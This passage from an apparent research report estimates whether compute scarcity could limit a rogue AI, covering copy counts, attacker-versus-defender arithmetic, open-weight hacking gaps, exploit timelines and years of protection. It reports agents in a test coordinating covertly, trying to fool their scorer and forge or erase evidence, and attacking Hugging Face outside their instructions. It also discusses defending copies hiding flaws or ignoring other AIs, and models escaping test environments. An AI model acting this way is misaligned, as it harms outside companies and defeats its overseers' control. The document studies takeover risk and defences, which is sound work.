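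However, the half-H100 rate comes from software tasks, and controlling a robot may take much more compute. Byrnes describes a scenario in which robots rebuild industry after a catastrophe. One remotely controlled robot, with a server and a solar cell, builds a second from salvaged car parts. The two then build more, and after 20 doublings there are a million. If each robot needed 10,000 H100s, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would be enough to control only 1,200 to 1,600 robots.

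The survivors would also need their own electricity, because most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks without people. Solar panels and chips can last for decades, so a small population with both would have time to rebuild.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for each route. They are comparisons with human groups and not the results of any test.

| Route | Ability of each copy | Copies | H100-equivalents at half per copy | Other main requirement |
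|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman strategists | Far above any person | 1 to 100 | Rate does not apply | People or machines to carry out plans |
| Staff of an AI laboratory | Expert researcher | 1,000 to 10,000 | 500 to 5,000 | Chips for experiments and training |
| A state's skilled workers | Expert in many professions | 1 to 10 million | 0.5 to 5 million | Human allies, weapons or robots |
| Self-sufficient population | Expert, and able to control robots | Millions to tens of millions | Millions, or far more if robots need extra computing | A similar number of robots |

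### Can numbers replace ability?

The population argument treats an extra copy as an extra worker. This works for jobs that split into independent parts, but if one copy cannot solve a problem, a million copies may not solve it either. Tadepalli's model of AI research gives a rough idea of how quickly extra copies stop helping.

Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks in a project. If L is the number of people and X the number of copies, each as productive as one person on the tasks it can do, total output is

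[α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ again measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. When there are too few copies to cover all the tasks they could do, people help with those tasks too and output is simply L + X. The table applies the model to a project with 100 people, using Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ. Each entry shows output as a multiple of what the people could produce alone.

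| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 315 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 7,780 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million raises output by about 1 percent if the AI can do half the tasks, and by about 50 percent if it can do 90 percent of them. With 100,000 copies, raising the share of tasks the AI can do from 90 to 99 percent more than quadruples output. With only 1,000 copies, the same improvement makes almost no difference, because the project has too few workers.

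If there are no people, output is zero unless the AI can do every task. This is one reason a rogue AI would want human allies. But the model describes research, in which every task has to get done. An AI seeking power can choose a plan that avoids what it does badly, so the model probably overstates how much a missing skill would hold the AI back.

Numbers help most when one success is enough for everyone. If each copy has a chance p of finding a weakness in a computer system, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of N copies finds it is

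1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 percent, a single copy will almost certainly fail, but 700 copies have a 50 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if each copy also has a 0.1 percent chance of giving the plan away, 700 copies have only a 50 percent chance of keeping it secret, and 10,000 have almost none. More copies can therefore make a covert takeover less likely to succeed.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

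An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what a large group of agents can do without anyone organising it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a given flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

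It began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the flaw they were given could not open the software. One of them set up a message board on July 8, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By July 13, the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored their work.

The agents divided the labour much as a company would. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

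The attack on Hugging Face depended on both discoveries by individual agents and the number of agents involved. One agent found working login credentials on the internet and, a day later, a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data by uploading a malicious dataset. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to use it. That afternoon, one of them ran its own code on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined.

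The agents often failed to coordinate. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another gave instructions to leave shared files alone, then discovered that someone had overwritten them. After an agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

The group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when METR's investigation ends. METR could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much was a distraction. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it says these agents are often unreliable, so its counts are approximate.

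These agents were trying to pass a test, and attacking a company is far less ambitious than taking over a country. But the attack needed very little compute. At half an H100 per copy, 1,200 agents would use about 600 H100-equivalents, less than 0.04 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Even if each agent had used a hundred times as much, a chip shortage would not have stopped them.

### Are copies like people?

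Comparisons with human populations assume that a million copies think as independently as a million people. Copies of one model have the same training and therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of N copies is only as reliable as averaging

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent judges, and a million are worth only five. The formula doesn't apply to routine work, where copies can do separate parts of a job whether or not they think alike.

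The July agents made a mistake of this kind. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they thought the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained it, so they spent days trying to forge or erase evidence. OpenAI had not built that check, so the flags would have passed. Apparently none of the agents on the board found this out.

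Shared errors also help defenders, because a trap that catches one copy may catch them all. But a rogue AI could reduce this risk by using several different models, or by giving its copies different information and instructions.

Copies may cooperate more easily than people do. Human conspirators have to find recruits, pay them and trust them not to talk. Many of the July agents helped strangers even though this set back their own tasks, and most joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their instructions.

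Copies with good intentions don't necessarily make a good team, however. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

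Single agents put more weight on catching cases than teams did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 1 to 5 points for the two least capable. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents with a narrow assignment were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed missed cases, they more often ignored them or treated them as someone else's problem.

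A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, and cost was the other goal, so this does not show that teams are incompetent. But a takeover attempt would have requirements that affect the whole group, such as secrecy, and copies with narrow assignments might neglect them in the same way.

In the study, asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, but teams performed about as well as single agents when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and gave one agent the authority to fix any part of the program. A rogue AI could organise its copies the same way, so diffusion of responsibility is unlikely to protect people for long. The results also mean that a model which behaves safely alone may behave differently in a group, so tests of single copies cannot establish that many copies are safe together.

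Copies also lack bodies. Karnofsky answers this objection by asking how people would feel about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could hire people, control machines remotely and make money. The analogy shows why bodies are not essential, but people on another planet would have their own food and power, while copies depend on data centres that their opponents own.

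That dependence makes the copies easier to stop than a human population of the same size. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified in the Hugging Face attack, and activity dropped sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended. A group of copies that could suddenly lose most of its coordinators, for reasons it did not control, would be much weaker than its size would lead people to expect. People keep this advantage only while they know which copies are hostile and are willing to lose the useful work that other copies do on the same machines.

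The human comparison probably overstates what copies can achieve when they need independent judgement, physical work or safety from shutdown. But it may understate what they can do on computers, where hundreds of copies can learn of another copy's discovery within hours.

### What limits the risk today?

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

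If METR is right, people are safe at present because AI models lack the abilities a takeover would require, not because copies are scarce, and more copies of GPT-5 would not have supplied those abilities. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI in October 2025 already far exceeds the staff of any AI laboratory and is within the range for a state's skilled workforce.

Scarcity would start to matter when an AI gained those abilities, and only if each copy then needed enough computing. From the copies relation, a stock of C chips, of which the AI can use a share s, is too small for a threatening count of N* copies if

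c > C × s ÷ N*

OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a rogue AI could secretly use 1 percent of them and needed 10,000 copies, scarcity would stop it only if each copy took more than 1.7 H100-equivalents. If it controlled the whole fleet, that threshold would be 170. If it had the whole fleet but needed 3 million copies, the threshold would be just under 0.6, close to the half an H100 that copies already need on tasks they can do.

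A new ability might need much more compute at first. If Kidd's thousandfold multiplier applied to the half-H100 rate, each copy would need 500 H100-equivalents. An AI with 1 percent of the fleet could run 34 copies, too few to match a laboratory's staff. With the whole fleet, it could run 3,400, enough to match a laboratory of 3,000 researchers, but it would have almost no chips left for experiments.

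## Do efficiency gains help defenders and rogue AI equally?

Efficiency gains also help the people trying to stop a rogue AI. Companies and governments can run more copies of their own models to repair software, monitor data centres and search for hidden copies of the rogue AI. Suppose the defenders have 100 times as much computing power as a rogue AI, enough for 10,000 copies against its 100. If both sides' models become ten times more efficient, the defenders can run 100,000 copies and the rogue AI 1,000, which is still a ratio of 100 to 1.

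Whether the rogue AI is better off depends on its goal. In a direct race, only the ratio of its copies to the defenders' matters. If both sides are looking for the same software flaw and every copy is equally likely to find it first, the rogue AI has a 1 in 101 chance of winning, both before and after the efficiency gain. But some projects require a minimum number of copies, however many the defenders have. If it takes 1,000 copies to match the research staff of an AI laboratory, the rogue AI can do so only after the gain. The defenders' 100,000 copies help only if they can find the rogue AI and stop it.

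An attacker may also need to win only once. If it has a 1-in-101 chance of winning each race, it has a 63 percent chance of winning at least one of 100. If greater efficiency lets both sides search more software, there are more races, and the attacker wins more of them even if the ratio between the two sides stays the same.

On the other hand, a flaw that defenders find and fix is gone for good. Let p be the chance that one copy finds a given flaw, A the number of attacking copies and D the number of defending ones. If all the copies search independently, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw that every defender misses is

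(1 − (1 − p)^A) × (1 − p)^D

| Chance that one copy finds the flaw | 100 attackers, 10,000 defenders | 1,000 attackers, 100,000 defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.09% |

For the easiest flaw, the efficiency gain makes the attacker's chance about 850 times smaller, because the defenders now find almost every such flaw. For the hardest flaw, it makes the attacker's chance nine times larger. The attacker does best when the defenders' copies would find the flaw about once on average, so for any one hard flaw, efficiency gains help the attacker at first and the defenders later. Real defenders would do worse than the formula implies, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things and defenders still have to fix the flaws they find.

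### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine who gains when AI needs less computing. They write about training, and define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, in this case for training.

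Gains in either have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training a model to classify 93 percent of the photographs in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment buys a better model each year, which helps those with the most money as much as anyone else.

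Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who all hope to train a model with some "Capability X". The large developer succeeds first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer has trained models with abilities that the other two cannot afford.

The cost of developing a comparable model falls about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). At that rate, if a capability first takes a $1 billion training run, a company with $100 million can reach it after about two years, and a group with $1 million after a little over six. After the first two years, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost about $9 billion at the start.

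This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that new methods reach everyone at once and that people use only models they trained themselves. In reality, the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and keep their best methods secret, both of which extend their lead. But leaders can also publish a model's parameters, or thieves can steal them, and Pilz and colleagues point out that anyone who gets the parameters doesn't have to pay for training.

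The lead also shrinks if better performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read more than 99 percent of handwritten digits correctly, which left the richest developers little room to pull ahead. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects something similar for AI more broadly, with diminishing returns letting models trained on modest budgets approach the best ones. If that happens, the leaders' remaining advantage will be the ability to run more or faster copies.

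### Using the lead for defence

Pilz and colleagues argue that leaders could use their better models to protect everyone else, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models in other hands can exploit them. They say the leaders' models have to be far enough ahead, which is easier against individuals than against a hostile state that can train its own models. Somebody also has to pay for the work, since developers may have no commercial reason to do it, and governments may have to give AI systems access to sensitive networks or private messages.

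The technology must not favour attack too strongly either. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe, who reviewed military scenarios and found that the balance between attack and defence varied widely as both sides invested more.

Their argument mostly concerns people who get a dangerous ability some time after the leaders do. But a rogue AI may be the leader's own newest model, so it would have the ability from the first day. Defenders would then have more copies but no better model to use against it, and those copies may be of the same AI.

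Defenders could gain a lead later if the AI escapes and its former developer trains a better model. The escaped AI would also find it hard to keep up with efficiency gains, since many of them come from training new, smaller models. It would have to train a smaller version of itself, which takes chips, or switch to someone else's model, which might not share its aims. Defenders would get the next model from its developer. So the tenfold gain in the symmetric example is probably too high for a rogue AI with little hardware.

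### What a large fleet gains

Operators with many copies also get more output from each chip, because they can fill larger batches. Epoch AI estimates that on a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, ten copies use about 58 times as much chip time per request as a full batch of 870, and a hundred copies use about six times as much. A rogue AI with its own rack would therefore run far fewer copies than its share of the world's chips suggests.

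This handicap shrinks as the AI runs more copies, and at 1,000 copies its batches are as efficient as anyone's. It could also avoid the problem from the start by buying tokens from a company that hosts the model and batches its requests with other customers'. But the host could then read those requests or close the account.

Defenders can also get a new model early. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software before others had comparable tools. With access to the model, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

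According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers began building the system with an older model, Opus 4.6, and watched it work so they could improve its instructions. They then ran many searches at once on separate virtual machines, each assigned to a particular file. The number of copies mattered, but Mozilla also had to connect the searches to its ordinary bug-handling process, which included discarding duplicates of known bugs.

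The head start can be as short as two weeks, which is less time than many organisations need to install a single update. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai gave selected security partners access to its new model GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

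### Smaller hardware is easier to hide

For an AI in hiding, the size of the machine it needs may matter more than the cost of each copy. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B from LG scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

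Epoch AI concluded that anything the best models can do will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It also cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work may be longer. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that it would take about 18 months to fit the abilities of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from June 2026, on one RTX 5090. Closed models had similar hacking skills in February 2026, so by this forecast those skills would take at least 22 months to move from a data centre to a gaming card.

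Ten thousand such cards would cost no more than $25 million, and an AI that could break into home computers would not have to buy any. The cards could also be spread across thousands of places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking AI chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Inspectors could save effort by ignoring sites with few chips, but they may have to watch even fairly small ones, because several sites of around 5,000 chips might together train a large model.

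A rogue AI that only needs to run copies of itself could use much smaller sites than these. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to restrict how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. That would stop the chips from joining a large training run, but they could still run a language model efficiently.

However, the RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, and a newly dangerous AI would almost certainly be too large for it. The AI could split itself across many cards, but sending data between homes over the internet would make it slow. A version small enough for one card might lack the abilities that made the original dangerous. Consumer hardware therefore seems more useful to a rogue AI for surviving or running routine helpers than for the hardest parts of a takeover.

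### The open-weight gap in hacking

Attackers with a few data-centre chips can run much larger open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared such models with closed ones on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this network as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

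Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The institute treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The test network had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what any of these models could do against a well-protected company.

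Not all measurements show the gap closing. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026. CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

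Open-weight models help a rogue AI even if they are months behind the best models. It can use them to do work cheaply, and its activity is harder to pick out when thousands of people are running the same models on their own machines.

### Fixes take weeks to arrive

Finding a flaw before attackers do protects only people who install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old code with the new and build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. This used to take specialists weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

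*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could turn software fixes into exploits. The models received 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to ship the fixes to users.

The researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. It would have finished all eight before any computer on Microsoft's automatic update service received the fixes. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

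The Firefox tests used the JavaScript component without the rest of the browser's protections. A real attack also involves finding targets and avoiding detection. But the ability soon spread to open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before users could get the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

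Efficiency gains speed up this kind of attack without speeding up the defence. If users get a fix after 19 days, an exploit that takes 14 days to build leaves them exposed for five days, while one that takes an hour leaves them exposed for almost all 19. A further tenfold gain hardly lengthens the exposure, but it lets more attackers exploit more flaws for the same money.

Extra AI copies can help defenders test updates, but a hospital still has to switch off its equipment to install one, and medical devices and industrial controllers often have fixed maintenance dates. Finding flaws faster may even make these users less safe, because each fix gives attackers a clue about a flaw that these users haven't yet patched. Mozilla has shortened the wait for fixes by releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Xiao and colleagues also propose that developers rewrite critical software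 in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaws, so that there are fewer to patch.

### Hacking in 2026 as a partial test

Project Glasswing tried the defence that Pilz and colleagues had proposed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check, disclose and fix them.

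Fixes for open-source software fell far behind the discovery of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by May 22 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By late November, it had identified 5,087 flaws and confirmed patches for 629, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, the share with patches doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a confirmed patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

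The security firm VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 reported findings in early November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The volunteers and companies that maintain the software also have to spend time on false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found the low number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

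VulnCheck's count clearly misses much of the benefit, since Mozilla alone fixed almost twice as many security bugs in April. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An organisation with paid engineers and control over its software can make much better use of a lead in AI than a small open-source project can. A rogue AI could therefore choose to attack the small projects. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws from Glasswing that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have found the flaws in time, or most may not have been worth attacking.

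In October, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that they used OpenAI and Google models in their audits. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes were released, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Early discovery helped defenders, and so did the owners' ability to restrict their own websites, which doesn't require AI.

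The access effect showed up the next month. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The software developer jyn had warned in September that cheap open models were about to end Glasswing's head start, and that the remaining difficulty was deploying fixes.

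The agency's report suggests that better defences existed but many organisations had not adopted them. In such cases, the number of attackers matters more than the ratio of attackers to defenders, because thousands of extra defending copies do not help a company that has not installed its updates.

The attackers in that report were people using AI, often with models that were months behind the best. They could fail against one company and move on to the next, and most victims could repair the damage. The defenders could also generally rely on their own AI to work for them. An AI attempting a takeover would need lasting control over people who could otherwise cut off its chips and electricity, a much harder goal than breaking into computers. It might also be far more capable than any model in use in 2026. The year's attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether a takeover would succeed.

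### If the defenders' AI changes sides

Suppose the 10,000 defending copies come from the same model as the 100 rogue ones and secretly share their aims. The rogue AI then has 10,100 copies and the defenders have none. A tenfold efficiency gain raises the rogue total to 101,000. The 10,000 copies that protected the defenders in the symmetric case are now the main source of danger.

The copies could do harm without attacking anyone openly. A copy that searches software for flaws could leave some out of its report, and one that monitors other AIs could ignore what they were doing. The rogue AI would also learn which defences existed and when people checked them.

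The defenders could reduce the risk by using several unrelated models. If they split their 10,000 copies equally between two models and one sides with the rogue AI, 5,000 loyal copies would face 5,100 hostile ones. With ten models and one defection, 9,000 loyal copies would face 1,100 hostile ones, about 8 to 1. This helps only if the models are independent, and developers who use similar data and methods might produce several models with the same hidden fault.

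Pilz and colleagues recognise that developers may be unable to use their most advanced models for defence if those models are difficult to control. There are already signs of this problem. Anthropic's *Security* lists a July 2026 investigation that found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. These incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and defensive work would require giving AI systems access to similar tools. The incidents do not show that the model had hidden aims.

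Defenders can also rely on older or weaker models that people have had more time to study. Efficiency gains let defenders run more of these models and have several check each piece of work. But this gives up the defenders' lead in ability, and many weak checkers may all miss a trick that a stronger AI has designed to fool them.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2, which it could run without permission from OpenAI or anyone else. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Because GLM-5.2 came from a different developer than the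 attacking agents, it was less likely to share their aims, but the agents still broke in.

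## How many years of protection could scarcity give?

Defenders have more time to prepare if a dangerous AI starts out with too few copies to win. The length of this protection depends on how many copies can run when the dangerous ability first appears, how many it would take to pose a threat, and how fast the number that can run grows.

If N₀ copies can run at the start and the number grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

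N = N₀ × g^t

The window ends when N reaches N*, the threatening copy count. Setting N equal to N* and taking logarithms gives

window in years = ln(N* ÷ N₀) ÷ ln g

The ratio N* ÷ N₀ is the shortfall. If 1,000 copies would be threatening and only 10 can run, the shortfall is 100, and the window lasts two years if the number that can run grows tenfold each year. If enough copies can run on the first day, there is no window.

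The table applies the formula to three shortfalls. The results are plain arithmetic, not published forecasts.

| Shortfall | 3.4-fold growth a year | 10-fold growth a year | 25-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.6 years | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 11.3 years | 6.0 years | 4.3 years |

The 3.4-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast chip capacity grows for a model of fixed size, so the first column applies only if the computing needed per copy never falls. The tenfold rate combines that growth with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The 25-fold rate comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and is probably too high, because it counts the whole fall in prices as a saving in computation. All three columns assume that the AI's share of the chips stays the same.

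Chip capacity for agents may be growing faster than 3.4-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the higher figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. One year of data does not establish a trend, but if this growth continued alongside a threefold annual efficiency gain, the number of copies would grow about 14-fold a year and close a 1,000-fold shortfall in 2.6 years.

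The formula treats growth as smooth, but much of the saving comes in steps, as developers release new models. *Counting AGIs*, the AI safety course project that estimated how many copies could run in 2030, gives 100 days as a common length for a leading training run. If the window is shorter than a year, the date of the next efficient model may matter more than the average growth rate.

### When does the clock start?

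The period of protection starts when the dangerous ability first exists, even if nobody has noticed it. If a developer takes six months to recognise the danger, one year of protection leaves six months to act.

Windows also tend to be shorter for abilities that arrive later, because chips accumulate in the meantime. Suppose an AI would face a 1,000-fold shortfall if it appeared today. If it appeared later and still needed the same computing per copy, the shortfall would shrink 3.4-fold for each year of delay. After 5.6 years, there would be enough chips to run a threatening number of copies on the day it appeared. Altman cited this overhang as a reason to build AGI soon.

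Using more computing per copy at first can lengthen the window by starting it earlier, without postponing its end. In a footnote that *Counting AGIs* quotes, Davidson pointed out that developers could first automate every task by using an enormous amount of computing per copy. The AI workforce would then start out smaller than the human one. If a developer gets an ability one year early by using ten times as much computing per copy, then at tenfold annual growth the window is a year longer but ends on the same date.

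### How much do errors matter?

If the estimated shortfall is wrong by a factor of k, the end of the window moves by

ln k ÷ ln g years

At tenfold annual growth, a tenfold error in either the starting number of copies or the number that would pose a threat moves the date by one year. At 3.4-fold growth, the same error moves it by 1.9 years.

This makes rough estimates more useful than they might seem. Estimates of how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace in October 2025 differ by a factor of about 4,000, or 3.6 years at tenfold annual growth. The number of copies of an expert-level AI that would pose a threat ranges from 1,000, for a small laboratory, to 10 million, for a state's skilled workforce, which is a difference of four years at the same growth rate.

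The same error in the growth rate changes a longer window by proportionally more years. Under Tadepalli's range for efficiency gains, the number of copies could grow 5-fold to 26-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold shortfall lasts 0.7 to 1.4 years, and a million-fold shortfall lasts 4.2 to 8.6 years. The main uncertainty is therefore whether there is a window at all when the shortfall is small, and how fast the number of copies grows when it is large.

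### A developer's own fleet

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The next table shows how long an AI that appeared then would need to reach two threatening numbers of copies: 3,000, which would match the research staff of a laboratory, and 3 million, which would roughly match the US armed forces. The calculation assumes that the fleet grows fourfold and efficiency improves threefold each year, so the number of copies grows 12-fold a year.

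| H100-equivalents per copy | Share of fleet | Copies at the start | Years to 3,000 copies | Years to 3 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 3.4 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 34,000 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 500 | All | 3,400 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 1% | 34 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The rate of half an H100 comes from tasks that AI can already do. Multiplying it by 1,000, Kidd's figure for how much more compute a new ability needs, gives 500 H100s. At that higher rate, an AI that controlled the whole fleet but needed half the chips for experiments would have to wait about three months to match a laboratory's staff.

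The fleet has grown since 2025. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, the windows for an AI that appears at the end of the year will be about seven months shorter than those in the table. Smaller corrections make little difference. For example, Microsoft and other cloud companies also run OpenAI's models for their own customers. Counting those chips might add 25 percent to the fleet, which would shorten the windows by about a month.

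Growth may slow. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If OpenAI's fleet also grew only threefold a year, the longest window in the table would lengthen from 4.6 to 5.2 years.

A change in the AI's share of the fleet could matter far more. Going from 1 percent of the chips to all of them would immediately give an AI as many extra copies as 1.9 years of growth. Suppose it starts with 34 copies and takes over the scheduling system after a year. The takeover would raise the number of copies it can run from about 400 to about 41,000. The AI would therefore need 1.8 years to match a laboratory's staff only if the developer can keep it from using more of the chips.

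### A rogue AI with a fixed budget

At November's rental prices, half an H100 costs about $13,600 a year. With a thousandfold premium, a single copy would cost $13.6 million a year. An AI with that annual budget could run one copy at first, and could run 1,000 only after prices fell 1,000-fold.

If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the AI could afford 1,000 copies after 3 to 4.3 years. Their 90 percent intervals for the two exams run from 2.4-fold to 26-fold a year, which widens the range to between 2.1 and 7.7 years.

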